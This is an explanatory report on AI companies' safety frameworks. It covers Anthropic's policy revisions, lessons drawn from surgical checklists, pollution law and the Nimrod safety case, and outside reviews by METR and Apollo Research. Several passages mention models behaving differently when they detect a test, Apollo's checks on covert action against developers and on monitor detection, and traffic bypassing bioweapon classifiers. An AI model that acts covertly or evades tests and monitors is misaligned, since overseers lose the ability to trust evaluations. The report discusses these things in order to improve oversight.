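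Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more. He thought that much of the first version and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem far firmer than they should have. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. There had been an earlier sign that the company was less prepared to stop than it seemed. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, noted that by March 2025 Anthropic had removed its original promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

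The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the most careful case that Anthropic should face consequences for breaking its promise, even if it had good reasons. He did not think it should keep a bad rule merely because it had promised to, and he thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But he argued that voluntary commitments are enforced only by the anger of people who relied on them. By this argument, when Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable, he is objecting to what made the policy worth having. Mowshowitz added that if Anthropic's promise depended on what its rivals did, the company should have made this much clearer. He would now describe its plans as intentions, and he expects it to invest less in precautions without the prospect of having to stop.

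Karnofsky wants critics to ask whether a revision is good, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong, because otherwise companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. He also denies that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, since version 3 took a year from when he started pushing for it in February 2025. He doesn't believe the old policy ever made staff put its goals above everything else. In his experience, people worked towards a goal because they knew it was public and that the leadership would be annoyed if they missed it, and this can still be true of the new goals.

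The model can include this disagreement if the firm has a third option, openly rewriting its policy so that the duties no longer apply. Suppose that 4 of the firm's loss of 10 is damage from the unprotected AI model, and the other 6 is blame for wrongly claiming that the AI model was below the threshold. With p at 30% and C at 6, the expected loss from silence is still 3. An open rewrite avoids the blame, so its expected loss is 1.2 plus any loss from public anger. The firm rewrites its policy if anger adds 1, for a total of 2.2, but stays silent if anger adds 3, for a total of 4.2.

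Anger at open revisions can therefore make a firm less honest, as Karnofsky fears. It makes the firm keep its promise only if the firm would also be penalised for breaking it silently, which requires someone who can find out what the firm's evidence shows. Mowshowitz's position is compatible with this, because he considers a silent breach worse than an open one, although the public can usually see only open breaches.

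Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 is the closest it has come, although a few weeks is much less than the old policy might have required.

### Dangers that nobody wrote down

The critics from MIRI complain instead that the frameworks were too confident from the start, because a list of thresholds covers only the dangers that a company already understands. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A good plan would avoid the mines that people can detect, improve their ability to detect others, and allow for the ones they still can't find. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework and the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They concluded that most tried to avoid the detectable dangers, but that plans to allow for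 undetected ones were largely missing.

An if-then commitment takes effect only when the company finds a dangerous capability, so if the tests miss one that the model has, no duty applies. None of the five frameworks adequately allowed for this. The paper illustrates the problem by adding words that the companies left out. Anthropic described a set of safeguards as appropriate for all its current models, and the paper inserts "we believe". Google DeepMind referred to models that pose a risk of severe harm, which the paper changes to models that "we assess to" pose such a risk.

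An example shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability on the company's list. The tests would detect it 80% of the time, and the safeguards would then work 90% of the time. This leaves a 2% chance that the model has a listed capability that the tests miss, and a 0.8% chance that the tests find one but the safeguards fail. If there is also an independent 5% chance of a dangerous capability that nobody thought to list, the total risk is about 7.7%. Making the safeguards perfect would remove only about a tenth of this risk.

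Collman and colleagues also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy. The company left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough, but the same policy required a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. To make that case, Anthropic would have needed to show that the risk from persuasion was low, and its lack of understanding was not evidence that it was.

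Collman and colleagues would have companies publish an estimate of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, how they balance false alarms against missed dangers, and how much remaining risk they accept, and explain each figure. Other people would certainly dispute the figures, but Collman and colleagues consider this the main reason to publish them. A company that thinks the danger is small should let others see why. Anthropic's Risk Reports now partly do this, although their key conclusions are in words instead of numbers.

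Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards at the time, had made a related argument soon after METR published its proposal in 2023. He compared the proposal with ISO 31000, an international risk management standard under which an organisation first specifies how much risk it is willing to take, then analyses its risks and reduces those that are too high. Responsible scaling policies started from capabilities instead. Campos asked why it should matter whether most people with a life sciences degree could make a biological weapon with a model's help. He argued that without a limit on the risk itself, nobody could say whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could.

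Campos was especially critical of METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause". In his view, it effectively cancels the commitment, because every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading, because nobody had shown that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Supporters replied that the policies did not have to be sufficient. A policy that cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 1% would still leave far more risk than a private company should impose on everyone else, but it would be a great improvement, and it could make stricter regulation easier to pass. The argument about regulation has since become weaker. Despite the new laws in California and the European Union, by 2026 Hubinger considered it extremely unlikely that the policies would turn into the regulation he had hoped for.

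Campos and the MIRI critics both object to what companies chose to write down and want them to write down more, so their proposals face the same incentive problem. A company that must stop when it estimates the total risk at more than 1% has a strong reason to arrive at 0.9%, and a subject as vague as unknown dangers gives it plenty of room to do so. Collman and colleagues recognise this pressure, and suspect that an honest estimate would scare off investors and make policymakers ask whether the companies should exist at all. They would accept private disclosure to auditors and regulators with the skill to spot mistakes and the power to halt dangerous research. Campos wanted an independent body to choose the forecasters and experts who would estimate the risk. These arrangements would do more to prevent a biased estimate than switching from capabilities to total risk would.

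### Bad rules and the effects of having rules

Some of the harms in Karnofsky's account came from rules that Anthropic could have chosen better. Habryka thinks people with a background in computer security could have told the company it couldn't keep out state-backed hackers while developing AI at full speed. Karnofsky admits he promoted such goals partly because he assumed companies would object to any they couldn't achieve. For the new Roadmap, Anthropic took two steps it could also have taken in 2023. It asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible, and it considered when it might regret the commitment.

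But better drafting has limits. Thomas thinks it was extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance, and that learning this was one benefit of a voluntary policy, since a company can drop a bad rule more easily than a legislature can. The loss of trust was easier to avoid, because Anthropic could have kept every threshold and stated prominently that it would reconsider them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones.

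The neglect of unlisted work is harder to avoid, because any published goal draws effort away from unpublished ones. This applies to the Roadmap as much as to the old security standard. A company can reduce the problem by choosing broader goals or reviewing them more often, but it can't remove it entirely, because the purpose of a goal is to influence where people put their effort.

A company is most reluctant to declare a threshold crossed when it makes the finding itself and that finding triggers a very expensive duty all at once. Splitting the duty into stages would help. In the earlier example, a firm with an expected loss of 3 refused duties that cost 6. If the first stage cost only 1 and halved the expected loss to 1.5, the firm would accept it because the reduction in expected loss exceeds the cost. The firm would still refuse a second stage that cost 5, but the model would have some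 protection instead of none.

Chris Painter of METR worried that replacing all-or-nothing thresholds with gradual duties could let danger increase slowly, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. To guard against this, a company could keep one clear threshold for telling the public and regulators, which takes little effort, and add the more demanding safeguards in stages.

Removing the duties would not remove the pressure. A finding of high risk in a Risk Report would alarm customers, investors and regulators even if it did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. In the model, C would be lower than the cost of a pause but above zero. The report's writers would still know which conclusion their employer preferred, and readers would have no fixed threshold to compare the report with.

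## What other hazardous fields learned from codifying safety

AI developers have had safety frameworks only since 2023, so little evidence exists on whether fixed procedures or case-by-case judgement prevents more harm. Other fields have decades of experience. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgement, hospitals have introduced checklists, American states have required factories to write their own pollution plans, and the British military has used safety cases for its aircraft.

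### Formulas against experts

A psychologist can read a patient's file, talk to the patient and form an overall impression of whether the patient is likely to attempt suicide. Researchers call this clinical prediction. In mechanical prediction, a formula or table converts information about the patient into a forecast. The mechanical method is potentially fully reproducible, because anyone who enters the same data gets the same answer (Aegisdottir, 2006).

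Grove, Zald and colleagues compared expert judgement (clinical prediction) with formulas (mechanical prediction) in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The formulas' advantage did not depend on the experts' experience, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviews to draw on.

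These studies compare ways of combining evidence. People are often good at noticing what matters, but unlike a fixed formula, they may give the same fact more weight in one case than in another. A developer could therefore decide in advance how to combine the results of several biological tests, instead of letting a committee form an overall impression. Experts would still have to design the tests.

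Formulas also don't account for facts that nobody built into them. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started this debate, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. If the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But experts who are free to override a formula may start to see such exceptions where there are none.

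### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require people to share their judgement. For instance, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps and the likely blood loss, and the anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient.

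*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. Each hospital had a local investigator to lead the project and a full-time data collector trained by the researchers. Deaths fell by almost half, and hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry made hospitals report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes over three months before and three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, and found no significant improvement in deaths or complications.

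| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complication rate before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Source of outcome data | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |
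| Support for staff | Local leader, training and visits from researchers | Optional materials; no required team training |

The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. At 95% confidence, the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small fall that Urbach and colleagues observed was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations. But the data rule out a fall by nearly half, like the one in the first study.

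One explanation for the difference is that many Ontario teams said they used the checklist without actually carrying it out. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Urbach and colleagues did not observe what the teams did.

Observers elsewhere have found large gaps between reported and actual use. In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced a checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues had operating-room staff discreetly watch 854 operations at ten hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Teams confirmed the patient and the procedure in at least 95% of cases, but discussed the anaesthetist's concerns in only 39% and the expected blood loss in 19%. Biffl and colleagues also cite a British study in which audits recorded checklist use in 95% of cases, while observers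 found that teams had communicated all the information in only 55%.

The Colorado teams also skipped many simple checks. They displayed essential imaging in only 36% of cases and considered whether the patient needed a beta blocker, a heart drug, in 23%. Singer (2024) found that teams completed at least 80% of checklist items in only about half of operations, and that they did better where surgeons believed in the checklist. Some omissions may have been harmless, since a check on blood loss hardly matters in a minor operation. Biffl and colleagues did not measure whether patients came to harm.

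A programme in South Carolina gives some evidence that better adoption of surgical safety checklists saves lives. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe it in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*. Hospitals volunteered for the twelve-part programme and formed teams of clinicians and executives to lead it. At the fourteen hospitals that completed it, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while at the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. However, hospitals willing to finish such a programme may have been improving in other ways too.

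The Ontario result also has possible explanations other than paper adoption. Patients in Ontario were already much less likely to die, partly because 61% of the operations did not require a hospital stay, so there was less room for improvement. In the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths was not statistically significant at the four hospitals in rich countries. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals also reported a special intervention or educational programme, although the quality may have varied.

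The first study may have overstated the benefit as well. It had no comparison group, and people often perform better when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the teams still knew about the project. At one hospital, staff completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the new introductions and briefings helped, but the researchers could not measure these.

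Adoption only on paper is therefore probably part of the explanation, though nobody has shown how large a part. The more certain lesson for anyone checking a safety procedure is that actual performance can be at almost any level even when reported compliance is 98%.

### Laws that require a plan

Under a checklist, someone else decides what staff must do. Some environmental laws instead require each firm to review its production and develop its own goals and procedures, much as AI developers write their own procedures in their safety frameworks. This approach, called management-based regulation, doesn't specify how firms must reduce risk or what result they must achieve.

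Bennear (2007) tested this approach in *Are management-based regulations effective?* Fourteen American states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared changes at plants the laws covered with changes at other plants. The covered plants made larger cuts in the weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical instead of treating the waste. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also compares states that adopted programmes at different times, reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

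The evidence is limited because plants reported their own releases, and the states that chose to pass these laws may have had other reasons to improve. Weight is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a plant could cut its releases of a mild solvent by tonnes and still release a few kilograms of something deadly.

Still, Bennear's findings are encouraging for safety frameworks, because they suggest that a duty to plan can change what firms do even if the government does not dictate the plan. One plausible reason is that planning helps firms find savings. A factory that releases chemicals is often wasting materials it paid for, so a manager who looks for ways to pollute less may find ways to spend less. An AI developer that looks for ways to reduce catastrophic risk is more likely to find measures that lose it money, such as delaying releases or adding classifiers that annoy customers,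 so it may have much less reason to carry out an equally good plan.

Voluntary planning has a weaker record. Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry's trade association, required managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks. It didn't require any particular technology or level of performance (Coglianese and Nash, 2006). *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. Dirtier firms may have joined to improve their reputations, but membership evidently didn't make them catch up. Unlike the state laws, the programme had no legal force, and the trade association at that time had no serious penalty for members who did little. The early AI safety frameworks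 were closer to Responsible Care than to the state laws.

### A safety case that missed the danger

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his speech *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Charles Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, explained that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaked fuel. He called it "an accident waiting to happen".

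The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced a safety case for the Nimrod a year or two before the accident, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

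The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so drawing up its safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise." Thirty successful years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A fleet with a 1% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault has a 74% chance of going 30 years without such a loss (0.99³⁰). QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the safety case without properly checking it.

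Haddon-Cave found similar faults in many other military safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists excessive length, obscure language, a failure to concentrate on major hazards, and routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, to come from the people who operate the equipment, and to be called "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assembling proof of safety. Anthropic's Risk Reports have nearly the name he wanted and are written by people who know the models well, though these people have a stake in what the reports conclude.

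The review shows that requiring a safety argument doesn't guarantee that anyone will think it through. This safety case could have satisfied a reviewer who checked only that it existed, covered the required topics and had an independent adviser's approval. But a single disaster can't show how often safety cases fail or how many accidents they prevent, and faults are easier to see once an aircraft has crashed.

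### Why checks drift towards paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often can't observe whether an organisation does its real work well, so they check its systems of control, which leave records. The organisation then puts effort into producing good records. Power described two ways this can go wrong, which he called decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, specialists keep the auditors satisfied while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit's measures start to shape the work itself, and staff begin to treat a good score as the goal.

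Records alone make it hard to tell whether people are following a safety procedure. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that surgical checklists at a hospital in Croatia were 78.3% complete at the start of the study and 94.7% complete after a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit. Because the researchers scored completed forms, the increase doesn't show whether teams had begun to talk through every item or someone had simply begun to fill in every box.

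Power's book is an interpretation based largely on British institutions, and it does not measure how often audits go wrong. Although records can reveal serious failures, such as a test that nobody ran, his argument is most useful as a warning about the limits of what a good audit result can prove. A reviewer of a safety framework might confirm that a committee met, received a report and recorded its approval, without learning whether anyone challenged the report.

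In *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two views of what rules are for. On one view, experts design rules to limit what workers may do, and managers should suppress any violation. On the other, rules are a resource for skilled workers, whose competence is largely the ability to adapt them to circumstances the rule-writers did not foresee.

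A framework might, for example, require testers to give a model two hours for each task, and a model might still be making progress when the time runs out. A tester who treats the rule as a limit stops the test and records a failure. A tester who treats it as a resource lets the model continue, reports both results and asks for a change to the rule. The second approach gives a better estimate of the model's abilities, but a tester could use the same freedom to stop early when a model is about to reach a threshold.

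Experts can also adapt gradually to a danger until they no longer notice it. The Nimrod fleet's history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed no one. Hale and Borys therefore proposed that organisations monitor how people use rules, discuss departures from them openly, and revise them regularly with the people who have to follow them. They offered this framework for others to test and had not yet shown that it works. An AI developer using it would let testers depart from a procedure as long as they recorded the change and the reason before they knew the result. A fixed rule could still forbid changes that make a threshold harder to reach.

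### How far the lessons apply to AI

The psychologists could compare formulas with experts because they eventually learned what had happened to each patient. They could then see which facts had predicted the outcome and correct the formula. Surgeons and hospitals also learn quickly whether a patient has died. But catastrophes from frontier AI would be rare, and the first could do too much damage for anyone to learn from it.

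The eight-hospital study shows how much data a direct test would need. Suppose each of twelve AI developers had a 1.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the same as a surgical patient's chance of dying before the checklist was introduced. Haynes and colleagues observed 3,733 operations in their first period. Observing as many company-years would take 311 years (3,733 ÷ 12), and researchers would then need a similar period to see whether a new safeguard had helped. By then, the companies and their models would no longer resemble those at the start.

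So nobody can build a formula for catastrophic AI risk the way psychologists built theirs. A developer could still choose a few warning signs and give them equal weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that such crude formulas often predict better than experts. But his formulas used signs that researchers already knew to be relevant, and he could check the predictions. A developer that counts five warning signs for biological weapons has no past attacks it can use to check whether it chose the right ones.

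This does not make expert judgement more trustworthy, because experts also learn from feedback. A biologist who has never seen anyone build a weapon with an AI model's help has had no chance to find out whether their instincts are right. When neither method has a track record, the choice between them depends more on other considerations, such as how well each withstands commercial pressure and copes with unforeseen dangers.

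Some parts of the problem produce frequent outcomes. A developer can record thousands of attempts to get round its filters, count how often its classifiers block harmless requests, and time how long staff take to respond to an alert. It could reasonably use a formula to choose which conversations a person should review, because reviewers would soon find out when the formula was wrong. A formula is much less suited to deciding whether a new ability creates a threat that nobody has listed.

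Even for these parts, rules go out of date faster in AI than in surgery. Routine operations change slowly, and nobody is trying to cause the infections that a checklist prevents. People who want to misuse a model can study its safeguards for gaps, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. A safeguard that stopped 99% of attacks last year may stop far fewer once attackers share a method that works. A developer would need to keep measuring how well its safeguards work and expect to revise its rules, as Hale and Borys recommend.

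Surgeons and AI companies also face different incentives. A surgeon who skips a checklist item saves a minute and usually gains nothing if the patient does badly, whereas an AI company that understates a risk may gain months on its rivals, and most of the people it endangers are outside the company. So evidence that skilled professionals use discretion well may not apply to executives deciding whether to launch a model.

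In AI, the gap between reported and actual use is easier to study than catastrophe, because it can be found without waiting for a disaster. A tester could look for gaps like the one in Anthropic's biological classifiers by sending harmless imitations of dangerous requests through every route to the models, much as the observers in Colorado learned what surgical teams really did by watching them in the operating room.

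## How compliance and judgement are each evaluated

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, which could lead to opposite verdicts on the same decision. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic calls this a review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Other outside reviewers judge whether the reasoning in some of its Risk Reports is sound.

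If the right executives signed a weak argument on time, it would pass the procedural review but fail the substantive one. A convincing argument would fail only the procedural review if the company published it three weeks late.

| | Procedural compliance review | External review of a Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A third party that Anthropic commissions | Experts on dangerous capabilities who have no financial interest in Anthropic and whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust approves |
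| What they see | Not specified | The report, with redactions only for legal reasons, and answers to some questions |
| What counts as failure | Anthropic broke a main procedural commitment | The evidence or reasoning does not support the conclusion |
| What they can miss | A bad decision that followed every step | A safeguard that exists on paper but does not work in practice |

The policy describes the second review in much more detail. A firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation should not be a reviewer, because it would have little reason to be candid. Anthropic asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days and lets them criticise how it treated them. The policy has no such terms for the procedural review. Anthropic can choose the reviewer and scope of the procedural review itself, unlike those of an audit required by law.

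Anthropic must arrange the second review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. The Trust can also request one. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, but the announcement concerned the company's overall progress rather than a particular model, so the duty may not yet apply.

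### Lapses of unequal importance

The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the annual procedural review, and the company does not appear to have published one by December 2026. The nearest public equivalent is a review that it carried out on itself in October 2024. Anthropic listed four lapses:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
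- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic used the three-day delay to improve the tests, which probably made its evidence better. The missing techniques matter more, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can miss dangerous abilities. A reviewer who only counted breaches would overlook this difference. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and responded partly by extending the deadline to six months. An outsider could have confirmed the dates from records, but would have had to understand the tests to dispute the judgement about risk.

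Homewood and colleagues (2025) expect third-party compliance reviews to make companies keep more of their commitments and to reassure staff and outsiders. They also warn of leaks, extra cost and damage to a company's reputation. A company has to decide who reviews it, what evidence they use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect development and release, and when the reviews take place. For each of these questions, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. Anthropic's clause specifies little beyond roughly when reviews take place.

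The choice of evidence probably matters most. Documents alone would not have shown a reviewer that contractors' traffic was bypassing Anthropic's biological classifiers.

### METR's review of the reasoning

Substantive reviews have a longer public record. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and takes no payment for this work, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It first reviewed a pilot report in 2025. For that review, METR (2025) obtained private evidence in writing and in conversation, and found the redactions justified on balance. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

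METR was much more critical of the part of the February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model already did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey.

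The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

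Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of these exchanges, and it noted that people may be more reluctant to report a high risk in conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

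METR also thought the argument itself had a gap, because ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. AI systems that carried out all the experiments could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A company can't count on public use to fill gaps in its evidence, because there is none before a release or for a model that only employees use.

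A procedural reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic ran the survey and wrote up the results, and might even have caught the miscounted answer by comparing the report with the raw responses. But it took experience with similar surveys to doubt that employees could estimate AI's effect on their own work, which METR had found to be difficult in earlier research.

Substantive reviews are also limited in scope. METR did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons. It began work on 6 March 2026, when the contractors' traffic was still bypassing the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this bypass the most serious matter in the August Risk Report.

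### Access and the right to publish

For the February report, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR shared drafts with the company and published two versions of its review, one of the Risk Report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. This let Anthropic fix mistakes while readers could still see what METR had objected to.

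Anthropic gave up the veto in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see more and report their conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

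OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match this, but the programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. It has four assessors, each with a different subject. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has a team of six for four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out, they will test four claims:

- that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers
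- that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- that models have not attempted it during internal use
- that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

| Reviewer | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Private supplement and correspondence with staff | Could veto the review, but did not |
| SecureBio, on biological risk at Anthropic | Limited reviews | Must approve publication |
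| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, with some exclusions | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from inaccurate rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

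Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argued that interviews help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

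Von Arx's objection is serious for substantive review, since the evidence that would undermine an argument may be in a message that nobody thought to include in the file. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank can't choose its supervisor or end the supervision.

The OpenAI assessments all concern models, training and safeguards. None appears to cover whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework, so the company could receive four thorough substantive reviews without anyone outside it checking its compliance.

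### Grades for the documents

Most outsiders have neither kind of access and can assess only what a company publishes. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven criteria. Two cover effectiveness, including whether the framework allows for uncertainty. Three cover adherence, including whether the commitments are feasible and whether the people responsible have enough power and resources. The last two are transparency and outside scrutiny. Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete, and graders mark the framework from A to F on each criterion.

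A grader could assess transparency from the text alone, but would need to know how the company behaves to predict whether it will comply. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Researchers could fill out a survey, or they could discuss their grades in a workshop and then revise them. An auditor with access to staff and confidential information could grade the framework, which would give the best evidence on adherence. Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may grade inconsistently. They also weight the seven criteria equally, although the criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

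Stelling and colleagues used much narrower criteria. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores (65 per company). The table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that matched the best score on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
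| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements from other industries. But seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer. Even the best practices scored poorly on risk analysis, and some necessary methods may not exist yet. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and described open research questions instead of the measures against loss of control that Stelling and colleagues wanted.

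These scores partly reflect a view about how much companies should decide in advance. Stelling and colleagues give credit for specifying limits and safeguards beforehand, because outsiders can then predict what a company will do and notice if it weakens its standards. A company that made excellent decisions case by case but promised little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding them to account.

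The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses more than companies' safety frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies from A+ to F on six subjects: safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance, and public communication. The institute also sends companies a survey, with 16 questions on whistleblowing and others on outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams. The survey provides some evidence about conduct, although the companies supply the answers themselves.

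A high score for a company's written safety policy is weak evidence of how the company behaves. When Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score in 2025, some of Anthropic's traffic was already bypassing its biological classifiers. If a careful company scores low, the public has to trust that it is careful, and a new chief executive could abandon its precautions without breaking a promise.

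### Whether companies act on outside findings

A review reduces risk only if someone acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that this happens. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

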